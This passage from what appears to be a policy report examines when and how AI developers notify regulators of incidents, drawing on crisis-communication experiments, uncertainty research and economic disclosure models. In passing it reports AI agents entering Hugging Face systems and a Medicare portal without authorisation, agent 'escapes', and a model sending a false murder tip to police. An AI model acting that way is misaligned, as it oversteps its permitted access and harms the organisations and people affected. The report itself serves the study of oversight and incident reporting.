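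WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The panel thought WHO could have done so at least a week earlier, but was more critical of how governments responded. Many waited to see how the disease would develop, and the panel regarded February as a lost month. Faster notice from China would have helped only if governments had used the extra time. There was a similar delay at Services Australia, where staff took about a week to pass OpenAI's email to the Prime Minister's office.

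The panel also wanted WHO to have the power to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval. Under the Regulations, WHO generally keeps a country's reports confidential until certain conditions are met, such as the disease spreading across borders, and it consults the country before publishing. This protection exists because reporting an outbreak can harm the country that reports it. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. An AI developer deciding whether to report a strange result has similar reasons to hesitate.

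### Being first and being right

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US health agency, teaches officials six principles for speaking to the public in an emergency: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being first matters because people tend to keep trusting the source they heard from first. To be right, the CDC advises, officials should say what they know, what they don't know, and what they are doing to find out.

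By this definition, a message can be right even if it is early and incomplete. A phrase like "no evidence" makes that much harder. On 14 January 2020, WHO tweeted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence of the new coronavirus passing between people. Readers could easily take this to mean that the virus didn't spread that way, and six days later China confirmed that it did. OpenAI's statement about credentials in the Medicare case had the same fault.

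The two principles conflict more seriously when people want instructions, because people can't undo what they have already done. In February 2020 the CDC advised healthy people not to wear masks, and in April it recommended cloth face coverings. Both recommendations reflected its judgement at the time, but the reversal gave people a reason to doubt the next instruction. Where possible, early advice should therefore recommend actions that are easy to undo, such as holding back the housing agency's payment file for a few hours.

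The CDC's principle of being first can also make the developer and the regulator compete. The CDC wrote its principles for an organisation addressing the public. If the developer and the regulator follow them separately during an AI incident, each will try to publish before the other, and one will be surprised by the other's announcement. Deciding in advance which subjects each will address, as the Kemeny Commission recommended after Three Mile Island, would prevent most of this.

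### Which AI incidents these rules fit

| | Cyberattacks (NIS2) | Bank support (EU market rules) | Epidemics (health regulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | Affected organisation to national authority, within 24 hours of awareness | Bank to regulator, to seek consent for silence | Country to WHO, within 24 hours of assessment |
| Updates | At 72 hours, on request, and in a final report | Whenever the expected delay changes; regulator reviews at least weekly | Continuing, with no fixed interval |
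| Control of publicity | Authority can publish, or order the organisation to, after consulting it | Bank can stay silent with consent, until an accurate rumour spreads | WHO consults the country and usually waits for set conditions |

The intrusions at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal most resemble cyberattacks, and the 24-hour and 72-hour stages would suit them well. The big difference is that the developer behind the intruder is a company that can be contacted and has a security team and detailed logs. Unlike an ordinary attacker, it can explain which systems were entered. A rule for AI should therefore require the developer to report as well as the victim.

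Vulnerability disclosure fits a different case, in which an outsider finds a way round a model's safeguards and the developer has to repair them. The usual 90-day deadline before public disclosure may be too short, because developers often can't remove such a weakness completely, and the same trick may work on competitors' models. A go-between that can contact several companies at once would be valuable.

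The kind of secrecy used for a troubled bank is reasonable for the weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the US government in 2026, or for a stolen model that the thief hasn't yet learned to use, but it is a bad approach to most embarrassing incidents. Savers who leave a bank make it weaker for those who stay, so a false rumour can ruin a sound bank. When a city switches off a faulty AI agent, the developer mainly loses some revenue, and other cities are no worse off. A mild run might happen if thousands of customers moved to a rival provider in one afternoon and overloaded it, but that would be a reason to warn the rival, not to hide the incident from customers.

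Faulty updates are the AI incidents most like epidemics, because the same error can reach every customer within hours and each may think the problem is local. Somebody has to compare reports from different places, as WHO does. Chatham House, a British research institute, drew on COVID-19, the financial crisis and the WannaCry cyberattack to argue that governments in a crisis mostly use arrangements they already have. It urges AI companies to set up emergency channels with governments beforehand. Developers have a major advantage over health ministries because they can often reverse an update everywhere at once. They lose this advantage when they release a model's weights for anyone to download, because they can't recall or count the copies. A public warning may then be the only way to reach the people running them.

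## Experiments and field data on early disclosure and trust

We can't tell from the Cruise case how much of the officials' distrust came from the omission and how much from the car's behaviour. Experimenters can separate the two by giving everyone the same story of wrongdoing and changing only who reveals it. Researchers have run such experiments since the early 1990s, mostly on students or members of the public who read invented stories. They call it *stealing thunder* when someone reveals their own bad news before anybody else does.

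### Who breaks the news

Research on early disclosure began with courtroom trials. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) gave 257 college students one of three versions of an assault case. The first version left out a damaging fact about the defendant. In the second, the prosecutor raised it, and in the third, the defence raised it first. Students who heard the fact first from the defence were less likely to find the defendant guilty than those who heard it from the prosecutor.

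Two studies found that an organisation in crisis seemed more credible if it broke the news itself, according to *The Impact of the Content and Timing of Organizational Crisis Communication* (Claeys, 2012). One was by Arpan and Pompper (2003), who were interested in how organisations deal with journalists, and the other was by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), who also found that the crisis seemed less severe. *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found no effect on severity, so the credibility result is probably more dependable.

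Claeys and Cauberghe (2012) asked whether a company that reveals a problem first also has to apologise. They recruited 137 Dutch-speaking Belgians, aged 19 to 86, by email. Each read one of four versions of a story about fraud at a fictional computer hardware company. Either the company or the public prosecutor revealed the fraud, and the company either gave only the facts or added an apology. The table shows how credible readers found the company, on a scale from 1 to 7.

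| Who revealed the fraud | Facts only | Facts and an apology |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| The public prosecutor | 2.58 | 3.41 |

The company did clearly worse only when the prosecutor exposed it and it responded with bare facts. *How to tell the crisis* describes organisations that hesitate or say nothing because they fear the legal consequences of what a spokesperson says. For developers with the same fear, a short factual notice contains little for lawyers to object to, and it may do about as well as an apology if the developer discloses the incident before anyone else does.

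The table also shows that going first made no difference to trust in companies that apologised. Every average is below the midpoint of the scale, so people did not much trust even the companies that spoke first. The experiment was small, with about 34 people reading each version. If timing and wording had no combined effect, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong 5.6% of the time. That is slightly above the usual 5% cut-off, although Claeys treats the result as significant. Nearly a quarter of the people who read that the company had revealed the fraud didn't notice that detail.

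*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) gives a better estimate of the effect's size. The researchers pooled six of their own experiments, with 1,573 Canadian and Spanish undergraduates in total, including some with weak results of the kind that often go unpublished. The students read about a politician who had accepted money from a banned donor or a doctor who had given a patient poor care. They rated him as more trustworthy if he admitted it himself than if a third party revealed it, but the correlation was only 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the experiment that the researchers describe in most detail, with 201 students, his own admission raised the average rating from 3.76 to 4.75 on a nine-point scale.

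They also tested what someone can usefully say before all the facts are known. Some students read an admission that explained how the man had discovered the problem, and others read one that explained why he had decided to reveal it. Either explanation made him seem slightly more trustworthy, but no more expert, and giving both was no better than giving one.

A developer could easily do the same in a first notice. On the first morning it may not know what its agent did, but it knows how it noticed the problem and why it is calling. The engineer in the housing case could write, "Our monitor flagged an unusual number of closures at 09:30, and we are telling you now so that you can check them." As Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge, such explanations help only if they reflect well on the person giving them. OpenAI could not have fully explained how it found the Medicare intrusion without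 mentioning that it found it in August.

Being the first to disclose a crisis may help an organisation partly because people then give less attention to negative publicity about it. In an eye-tracking experiment, Claeys found that participants gave less attention to such publicity if the organisation had already revealed the crisis itself, and that the publicity did less harm to their opinion of the organisation. One explanation is that people value information less once it is no longer scarce. This loss of attention would be a problem in a regulator, who ought to examine the evidence just as closely after a company has volunteered it.

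### When nobody would have found out

Most of these experiments compare a company that confesses with one that somebody else exposes. An executive deciding whether to send a notice also considers the possibility that nobody will ever find out. Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, reviewed the earlier experiments on trials and politics, which generally found that people were most persuasive if the bad news never came out, less persuasive if they revealed it themselves, and least persuasive if somebody else did. Formal models can address how the chance of exposure should affect a company's choice.

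Kotowski mentions one exception, an unpublished 1996 experiment about a person who asks for a date after a recent diagnosis of a curable sexually transmitted disease. About 70% of participants agreed to the date if the person told them about the diagnosis, 60% if they never learned of it, and 50% if they heard about it from someone else. Honesty may help more when two parties expect to keep dealing with each other, as developers and regulators do, but one unpublished study is weak evidence for this. Kotowski's own experiment tested early disclosure in three settings to try to explain the inconsistencies in this research, but the results did not support its hypotheses.

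There is some evidence that people who confess seem more credible if a third party was unlikely to discover what they had done (Krylova and others, 2018, cited by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues). By this standard, OpenAI should have earned considerable credit for its email to Services Australia. It earned very little at first, probably because the email was late and didn't read like a confession.

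### Competence and integrity

People forgive mistakes more readily than dishonesty, and they respond differently to apologies for each. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues asked participants to judge a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier accounting job. Some participants were told that the applicant hadn't known the rules (a failure of competence), and others that the applicant had done it deliberately (a failure of integrity). An apology restored more trust than a denial after the failure of competence, but a denial worked better after the failure of integrity.

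The usual explanation is that people draw different conclusions from errors and from dishonesty. Even a skilled accountant sometimes makes mistakes, so one error is weak evidence of incompetence, and an apology suggests that it won't happen again. But most people assume that an honest accountant never cheats, so an apology for cheating mainly confirms that the accountant is dishonest.

*Verbal or Written?*, a later study of apologies, found that participants gave much lower scores for integrity after a failure of integrity (6.97 on average) than after a failure of competence (11.10). More surprisingly, they also gave lower scores for competence after a failure of integrity (7.05, against 11.19). Once people think somebody is dishonest, they seem to doubt that person's abilities too.

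This helps to explain why late notice does so much damage. If an agent enters a government server and the developer's monitoring misses it, officials can blame poor monitoring, which is a failure of competence. Once somebody at the developer understands what happened, silence starts to look like a choice. Australian officials couldn't tell whether OpenAI had spent its 29 days of silence about the Medicare portal checking facts, working through a backlog or hoping nobody would notice. None of these experiments varied how late an apology came, so this explanation is an inference from them, but it fits how ministers reacted.

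A company that is already late can still limit the damage by giving the date it found the problem and admitting that it should have written then. This presents the delay as slow handling, which is easier to forgive than concealment, but the company should say this only if it is true.

In the second experiment by Kim and colleagues, when later evidence showed that the applicant was guilty, those who had apologised kept more trust than those who had denied it. This suggests that a company at fault should not deny an accusation of dishonesty, although the paper could be read as supporting denial in every case. A guilty developer should expect such evidence to emerge, because developers keep detailed logs and investigators and parliaments have obtained many internal messages.

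People with a stake in a crisis also read a company's response more critically. Another of Claeys's experiments concerned a preventable crisis at a company that cleaned drinking water. Readers with a high personal involvement in the crisis thought better of the company if it accepted responsibility than if it denied responsibility. The response made no difference to readers who were less involved. An agency whose server an AI agent has just entered is clearly a highly involved reader.

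### Ranges and vague warnings

Provisional notices raise a different worry, that admitting uncertainty will make the sender look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated the figure and the report's writers on seven-point scales.

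| What people read | Trust in the figure | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the figures or their source, while the vague warning reduced trust in both. Across all four experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in the figures, by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.55 for vague warnings. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source. On the BBC site, readers who saw that unemployment was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as readers who saw 3.9% alone.

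A small loss of trust in a provisional figure may be desirable, since an official is right to rely on it a little less. The developer needs to protect the official's trust in the company, which reporting a range does not seem to reduce.

Another result is that adding only the word "estimated" did not make a figure seem less certain. The three-line notice in the housing case describes the closures as "about 900 (estimated)", which readers might take as a firm number. "About 900, and probably between 800 and 1,000" would be safer. The central figure is worth including because people trusted a bare range slightly less than a single number.

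In the third experiment, a range as wide as 17,000 to 215,000 for the fall in unemployment caused no detectable loss of trust when it came with a central figure. An honest early range for the Deepwater Horizon leak would have been even wider, and these experiments can't show whether people would have accepted it.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested during a real emergency whether disclosing uncertainty lowers trust. Between March and May 2020, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague warning that the figure was uncertain lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points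 and in the source by 0.12. In a British follow-up with 2,309 people, ranges around current and forecast deaths did not measurably lower trust, while vague warnings lowered trust in the figures but not in the source.

Expressing uncertainty did not increase trust in either of these two studies, whatever form it took, so a developer shouldn't expect to gain trust by admitting what it doesn't know. Averages can also hide some people's negative reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research on environmental health risks, in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

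Evidence on frequent updates is weaker. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment on British economic statistics, which found that warning people that an estimate was "likely to be revised" didn't reduce trust in its source. That supports ending a first notice with a similar warning. But participants in these studies read a single message and never saw the revised figure, so the studies didn't test how people react to a fourth correction in two days. Ranges should also help, because a developer that first reports "between 800 and 1,000" can later report 940 without contradicting itself.

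### False alarms

Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and officials may start to ignore a developer that keeps sending wrong ones. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied this problem in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads overnight, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. If they didn't salt and the roads froze, they paid a large penalty. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the aid recommended salting on nights when the temperature stayed above freezing.

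Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

For developers, this suggests that an occasional false alarm does less harm than they may fear, and that they would gain little by delaying every notice to avoid one. An adviser that almost never raises a false alarm usually has to stay silent about some real dangers. The engineer could also give a probability, such as "we think it is about 70% likely that nobody at your agency authorised this", which the agency could weigh against the harm of holding back its payments for a few hours.

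The public mailbox at Services Australia probably had the opposite problem, a very high rate of false alarms, because it attracted hoaxes. An agreed point of contact would keep a developer's notices separate from everyone else's, so staff could judge the developer on its own record.

Participants in the road task found out after each decision whether the temperature had fallen below freezing, but an official who receives a warning about an agent may never hear how it turned out. Developers should therefore send a closing message even when the warning was a false alarm. Without these messages, officials can't work out how much weight to give the next warning.

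### How environmental regulators treated companies that reported themselves

The best evidence on regulators' behaviour comes from pollution control. Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators later directed fewer of their enforcement resources at facilities that used the policy. These facilities also improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified.

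Arnold and Llerena saw the reverse after the Hugging Face breach, when companies that volunteered information received more scrutiny. One likely reason is that the environmental agency had promised leniency in writing, while AI developers have no comparable promise. The environmental violations may also have been less alarming. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared cases under the Audit Policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to concern reporting than emissions.

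An AI regulator that plans to reward openness should worry that a developer could build a good reputation by reporting dozens of harmless oddities while keeping quiet about a serious intrusion. The regulator should probably be lenient about the specific incident a developer reports, but slower to reduce its general oversight.

Inspections and penalties also seem to encourage companies to report their own violations. An earlier paper by Short and Toffel, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. AI developers face few inspections, so an offer of leniency alone might draw fewer reports from them than it did from polluters.

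The Audit Policy also gives a company 21 days to report a violation, starting when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that one has occurred or may have occurred. That is far too long for a fast-moving AI incident, but the policy usefully specifies whose awareness starts the reporting period. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's period would have started when one team first saw its agents' unauthorised messages, weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

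Toffel and Short's results are limited because facilities chose whether to report. Managers who came forward may already have been planning to clean up, and researchers can't observe their intentions. The study also concerns compliance over the following years, so it can't show whether calling on the first day is better than calling on the tenth.

### Officials are a different audience

Most of these experiments probably overstate how much an official's trust will rise when a company discloses an incident first. Lee found that the tactic worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them, and that it worked better on people attached to the brand. An official reading a notice from OpenAI or Anthropic will know that the company wants to make a good impression, and will have no reason to feel attached to the company.

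In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western cultures and concluded that early disclosure may not work in the same way, or as powerfully, everywhere. This matters for a developer that has to notify regulators in Canberra and Singapore in the same month.

The experiments may understate other effects. A student reads one story about an invented company and never hears of it again, so the experiments can't measure what an official learns from a company's fifth notice. Officials can check later whether the first notice was accurate, and they remember who made them look uninformed in front of a minister. Late notice from a company they deal with every month could therefore reduce their trust much more than a one-point difference on a questionnaire suggests. But officials who know the company's engineers well might forgive a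 delay that looks terrible to a stranger.

*Early COVID-19 Government Communication Is Associated With Reduced Interest* uses field data to link earlier official communication about the virus to less public interest in the QAnon conspiracy theory. However, governments that spoke early may have differed in many other ways that could explain the link, and interest in a conspiracy theory is an indirect measure of trust.

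OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations could provide better evidence about officials, because the delays varied. A researcher could ask each recipient when it heard, what the notice said, what it did next and how much it now trusts the company. The most serious cases may have taken the longest to investigate, so the researcher would have to compare incidents of similar severity. They would also need OpenAI's help to find the recipients.

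## Models of why firms delay and what silence tells a regulator

A survey of the organisations OpenAI notified would miss any incident that a company noticed but didn't disclose. Economists have studied this kind of silence with formal models since about 1980, usually with a seller facing buyers or a manager facing shareholders. The models help to work out when a firm benefits from hiding an incident and what a regulator should conclude from a month without a notice, but they can't show how often AI developers hide incidents. The dollar amounts and probabilities below are invented unless a source is named.

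### When silence counts as the worst news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller promises at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

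*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result and gives a firm facing its regulator as one example. It calls the listener's attitude "extreme skepticism".

Suppose a regulator knows that a developer has had an incident but not how bad it was. A minor incident would lead to 2 days of inspection, a serious one to 10, and a grave one to 12. All three are equally likely.

| Developers that stay silent | Inspection a silent developer should expect | Who would do better by reporting |
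|---|---|---|
| All of them | 8 days | Those with minor incidents |
| Those with serious or grave incidents | 11 days | Those with serious incidents |
| Those with grave incidents | 12 days | Nobody |

Once the others have reported, a developer with a grave incident gains nothing by hiding it, because the regulator already assumes the worst.

Regulators rarely reason like this, often because they don't know there is anything to be sceptical about. After the Cruise collision, officials knew about the crash but had no reason to treat the company's silence about a second movement as an admission. Milgrom's result requires a listener who can tell when someone is withholding information, and he left the case where the listener can't tell for later work.

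### When the company may not know

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) is the standard reference for the other case, in which outsiders can't tell whether a firm has news. A firm with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for a firm with none, as Kolb and Zhou (2026) explain in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same problem in several later models. Full disclosure fails when firms can't prove that they have nothing to disclose.

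In the example above, suppose the regulator thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer knows how bad the incident was. If developers with serious and grave incidents keep quiet, a silent developer should expect 9.2 days of inspection, because some silent developers don't know. That is less than the 10 or 12 days they would get by disclosing, so they do keep quiet, and the regulator hears only about minor incidents. Developers that don't know are also worse off, since they get 9.2 days instead of the average of 8.

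If the regulator raises its estimate to 80%, developers with serious incidents are again better off reporting them, and only grave incidents stay hidden. A regulator can therefore get more reports by learning how good a developer's monitoring is, because the excuse "we hadn't noticed" then becomes harder to believe. At present that excuse is often true. Anthropic, for example, took about ten weeks to notice that its model had sent a false murder tip to the police.

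### What a quiet month means

Often the regulator doesn't even know whether an incident has happened. Let *p* be the probability of an incident in a given month, and *q* the probability that the developer would report it promptly. If the month passes without a report, the probability that there was an incident is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + 1 − p]

The numerator is the chance of an unreported incident, and the denominator adds the chance that nothing happened. If *p* is 10%, the chance of a hidden incident after a month with no reports is 1.1% when *q* is 90% and 5.3% when *q* is 50%. The value of *q* depends on whether the developer notices incidents as well as on its honesty. If a perfectly honest developer notices only half its incidents, *q* can't be above 50%.

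The regulator has to estimate *q* from experience, so discovering one unreported incident changes how it should interpret later silence. Suppose it is 90% sure that a developer is candid (*q* of 90%) and gives a 10% chance that it is reticent (*q* of 50%). The chance of a hidden incident in a quiet month is then 1.5%. If a journalist reveals an incident that the developer never reported, the regulator's confidence that the developer is candid falls to 64%, because a reticent developer is five times as likely to leave an incident unreported. The chance of a hidden incident in the next quiet month rises to 2.6%. After a second such revelation, it would be 4.2%.

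Prompt reports restore a regulator's confidence more slowly than a discovered omission reduces it. A candid developer is only 1.8 times as likely as a reticent one to report a given incident, so it takes about three prompt reports to make up for one discovered omission.

Even small differences like these can change what a regulator does. If an inspection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a hidden incident is above 2%, then after the first surprise the regulator has reason to inspect in every quiet month. Days after the wiki episode came out, Senator Blumenthal requested a list of every escape by OpenAI's agents, which was a reasonable response to the same kind of doubt.

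### When to send a notice

Some companies intend to report but wait. Kolb and Zhou model a sender who receives one piece of evidence about a changing situation and wants the receiver to think well of the current situation. If the evidence carries a date that the receiver can check, the sender discloses good news immediately and holds bad news until it is too old to lower the receiver's opinion. It is easier for a developer to say "our agent entered your server in June, and we have since fixed the cause" than to report the entry in June. Without such a date, the sender may hold bad news much longer or never disclose it, because the receiver can't tell that it is old.

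Verifiable logs should therefore help, but the receiver in Kolb and Zhou's model only forms beliefs. It has no server to repair and doesn't punish delay. The dates in the Medicare case proved that the intrusion was old, but they also let Australian officials work out how long OpenAI had waited. A company that is already late might reasonably expect such dates to hurt it more than they help.

Waiting also preserves a company's option to say nothing if good news arrives, a point Kolb and Zhou credit to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011). In the housing case, the good news would be that a manager at the agency had authorised the closures. The option is valuable to the developer, but if the alarm is real, the delay harms the tenants.

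Under a simple rule, the developer should notify now if the probability that the incident is real, times the harm that the recipient could prevent with a day's warning, exceeds the cost of the notice. Suppose a day's warning would avert $500,000 of harm. A full notice that costs $50,000 in staff time, legal review and possible embarrassment if it proves wrong is worth sending if the probability is above 10%. A provisional notice that costs $5,000 is worth sending above 1%. This is a good argument for three-line notices and for laws that require information in stages. But the cost should include the recipient's time, or developers will send too many notices.

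If a company considers only its own interests and would bear just $25,000 of the $500,000, the full notice isn't worth sending even when the incident is certain, and the provisional one is worth sending only when the probability of an incident is above 20%. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine for late notice would add $100,000 to the company's stake and lower the threshold for a provisional notice to 4%.

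### Lighter penalties for companies that report themselves

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to set a penalty that persuades people to report harm they have caused without making them more willing to cause it. Those who report should pay the fine for staying silent multiplied by the chance of being caught, or slightly less. If a company that hides an incident has a 20% chance of paying a $1 million fine, a company that reports should pay just under $200,000. Both companies expect to pay about the same, so the incentive to prevent incidents hardly changes, and the authority saves the cost of finding those that report.

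The saving is greatest when the authority knows about the harm but not who caused it, because a confession ends the search. After the Hugging Face breach, law enforcement had a complaint about an unknown intruder until OpenAI identified its own models as the intruder. Kaplow and Shavell would also give a larger discount when the authority has little evidence. Evidence tends to accumulate, so the discount would shrink over time, which would reward early notice. They mention only in a footnote that an early report can limit the harm itself, as with a toxic spill. For a fast-moving AI incident, this may be the main benefit, which would justify a larger discount than theirs.

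On this reasoning, Australia should have been very lenient towards OpenAI, because it might never have discovered the Medicare intrusion otherwise. If the chance of discovery was 5%, the discount on the penalty should have been about 95%. Many voters would see that as letting the company off. A regulator that agrees with them could get better at discovering incidents itself, which would justify a higher penalty for companies that report.

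In Kaplow and Shavell's model with several kinds of harmful act, the authority most often examines those who claim to have done nothing and leaves alone those who confess to the worst acts. AI regulators can't ignore serious incidents that developers confess to, because they need to investigate them to contain the harm and learn from it. But they could direct more surprise inspections at developers that never report anything, which would help offset the extra scrutiny that companies now attract by volunteering information.

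The discount won't get everyone to report. Kaplow and Shavell note that some people stay silent because they underestimate the chance of discovery, and others because they don't know they have done anything reportable. The second explanation fits AI developers well, and a discount can't address it.

### Too many reports to read

A regulator could instead fine firms heavily for staying silent. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2011) explains how this can backfire, using the example of banks that must report suspicious transactions. The authorities fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. The bank is never certain which transactions are innocent. Moderate fines make it monitor carefully and report the suspicious cases. Very high fines make it report less suspicious ones too, to protect itself. If it reports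 everything, the authorities learn no more about where to look than if it had reported nothing.

The 2006 working paper version by Takáts gives American figures. The US Treasury's financial-crimes unit raised its fines for missing reports from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports filed each year by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. This pattern fits the theory, but a change in investigators' priorities after the September 2001 attacks might also explain the fall in prosecutions.

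Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that in most countries reports of suspicious activity increased in number and fell in quality. The Netherlands avoided this problem, so it isn't inevitable. The United States was still dealing with it in October 2025, when the Treasury's FinCEN and the bank regulators issued guidance meant to reduce unnecessary filings (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

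The timing rule gives a similar result for AI. If the fine for late notice were $50 million instead of $1 million, with the same 10% chance of discovery, a developer would send a notice costing $5,000 about any problem with at least a 0.1% chance of being real. Near that threshold, about 999 in 1,000 notices would be false alarms, and AI models behave oddly often enough to produce many of them.

Takáts assumes that the banks in this model can't convey in a short report how suspicious they are, but developers can state probabilities in their notices. The regulator could then read the 60% cases before the 5% ones, though somebody would still have to check whether the 5% cases turn out to be real about 5% of the time.

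Kaplow and Shavell want the penalty for silence to be as high as possible, while Takáts wants it to be moderate, mainly because they assume different things about what the company knows. Kaplow and Shavell's wrongdoers know what they did, but Takáts's banks are honest informants who are never sure whether wrongdoing occurred. A developer can be in either position, so it should face a heavy fine for hiding an intrusion it has confirmed, and a small fine or none for failing to pass on an ambiguous log entry.

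### How the assumptions change the answer

The table starts from the company above, which has $125,000 at stake if it stays silent about a real incident and can send a provisional notice for $5,000. Each later row makes one change.

| Change | Company sends the notice above |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| It pays a $50,000 penalty if the alarm proves false | 31% |
| Other authorities impose $100,000 in penalties if the incident is real | 20% |
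| It loses $30,000 of business to rivals whenever it sends a notice | 28% |
| Discovery of its silence would also cost it $1 million in later dealings | 2.2% |

*Penalties for being wrong.* A fairly small penalty for false alarms undoes most of the benefit of an easy-to-file provisional notice. Some penalty for lying is necessary, because Grossman's result depends on sellers being unable to lie. The law should therefore punish statements that a company knows to be false, but not honest errors in provisional notices. Takáts suggests charging a fee for each report to discourage defensive ones. This seems premature for AI incidents, because regulators aren't yet receiving too many notices.

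One authority's promise of leniency does little to encourage reporting if others can use the same report to punish the company. If the other penalties in the table reached $125,000, the company would never send the notice. Takáts describes a similar problem among American banks. After prosecutors brought a criminal case against AmSouth Bank, banks reportedly felt that too many authorities could bring cases against them, and the Justice Department centralised decisions about such cases. A developer that reports to California, New York and Brussels would want a similar assurance.

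Grossman assumed that the seller would never meet the buyers again, to make the case for concealment as strong as possible. Developers should be more open than such a seller because they will deal with the same regulators for years. But a good reputation also makes a single concealment more likely to succeed, because regulators worry least about silence from the company they trust most, so occasional checks on trusted developers are still worthwhile.

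In research on shareholder lawsuits, Dye (2017) found that higher damages for withholding bad news can lead to less disclosure, because investors who expect compensation worry less about silence. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024), in *Damages and Materiality*, show that over time higher damages can instead lead managers to disclose everything. Dye's result probably matters little to regulators, who don't receive compensation, but it could matter to an agency whose contract with a developer promises to cover its losses.

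Dye calls information proprietary if disclosing it could change a firm's future earnings. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye 1986) uses this idea to explain why managers disclose some things and not others. An incident notice may show rivals how a developer trains or tests its models, or send customers to them. Confidential notices reduce these risks, so the state laws' exemptions from public-records requests are useful even if the only goal is early warning.

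A rival or a victim may also know about the incident. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when hiding information is burdensome, one party's openness can encourage the other's. When disclosing it is burdensome, each may leave disclosure to the other, and the person who needs the information can end up worse off than with a single source. If one company's AI agent breaks into another company's service, both companies might wait for the other to call the regulator. Making notices less burdensome and penalizing concealment would make that less likely.

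## Proposed protocols and the exercises that test them

A developer with a duty to report must still work out what to write, whom to call and when to call again. Four proposals try to settle some of this beforehand. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a mandatory American system with a 24-hour deadline. The Frontier Model Forum wants governments to keep mandatory reports separate from voluntary sharing. Arnold and Llerena would sometimes accept a brief notice followed by a fuller report. OpenAI (2026) describes its own procedure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, and explains how it meets California's law and the European code.

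A personal proposal posted on an online forum also suggests how to divide up the work of the first 72 hours. Its writer considers it unfinished and invites criticism.

| | Ortega | Frontier Model Forum | Arnold and Llerena | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any event that weakens a safety claim made before release | Events that meet a precise threshold or harm category | Whatever would most change officials' view of the risks | Whatever the law requires; other contact if "advisable" |
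| First notice | Immediately, and within 24 hours of discovery | No figure; enough time for thorough analysis | Fast for the most severe incidents, slower for most | Within legal deadlines |
| Updates | No schedule | No schedule | Full report after the incident, or when officials ask | No schedule |
| Recipient | One government agency | A designated authority | Officials able to assess and act, often federal | "Appropriate authorities" |
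| Confidentiality | No rule | Legal protection for voluntary sharing | Clear rules; some reports anonymous and combined | No rule in its incident procedure |
| Public statement | No rule | No rule | Government may warn the public and vulnerable companies | No rule in its incident procedure |

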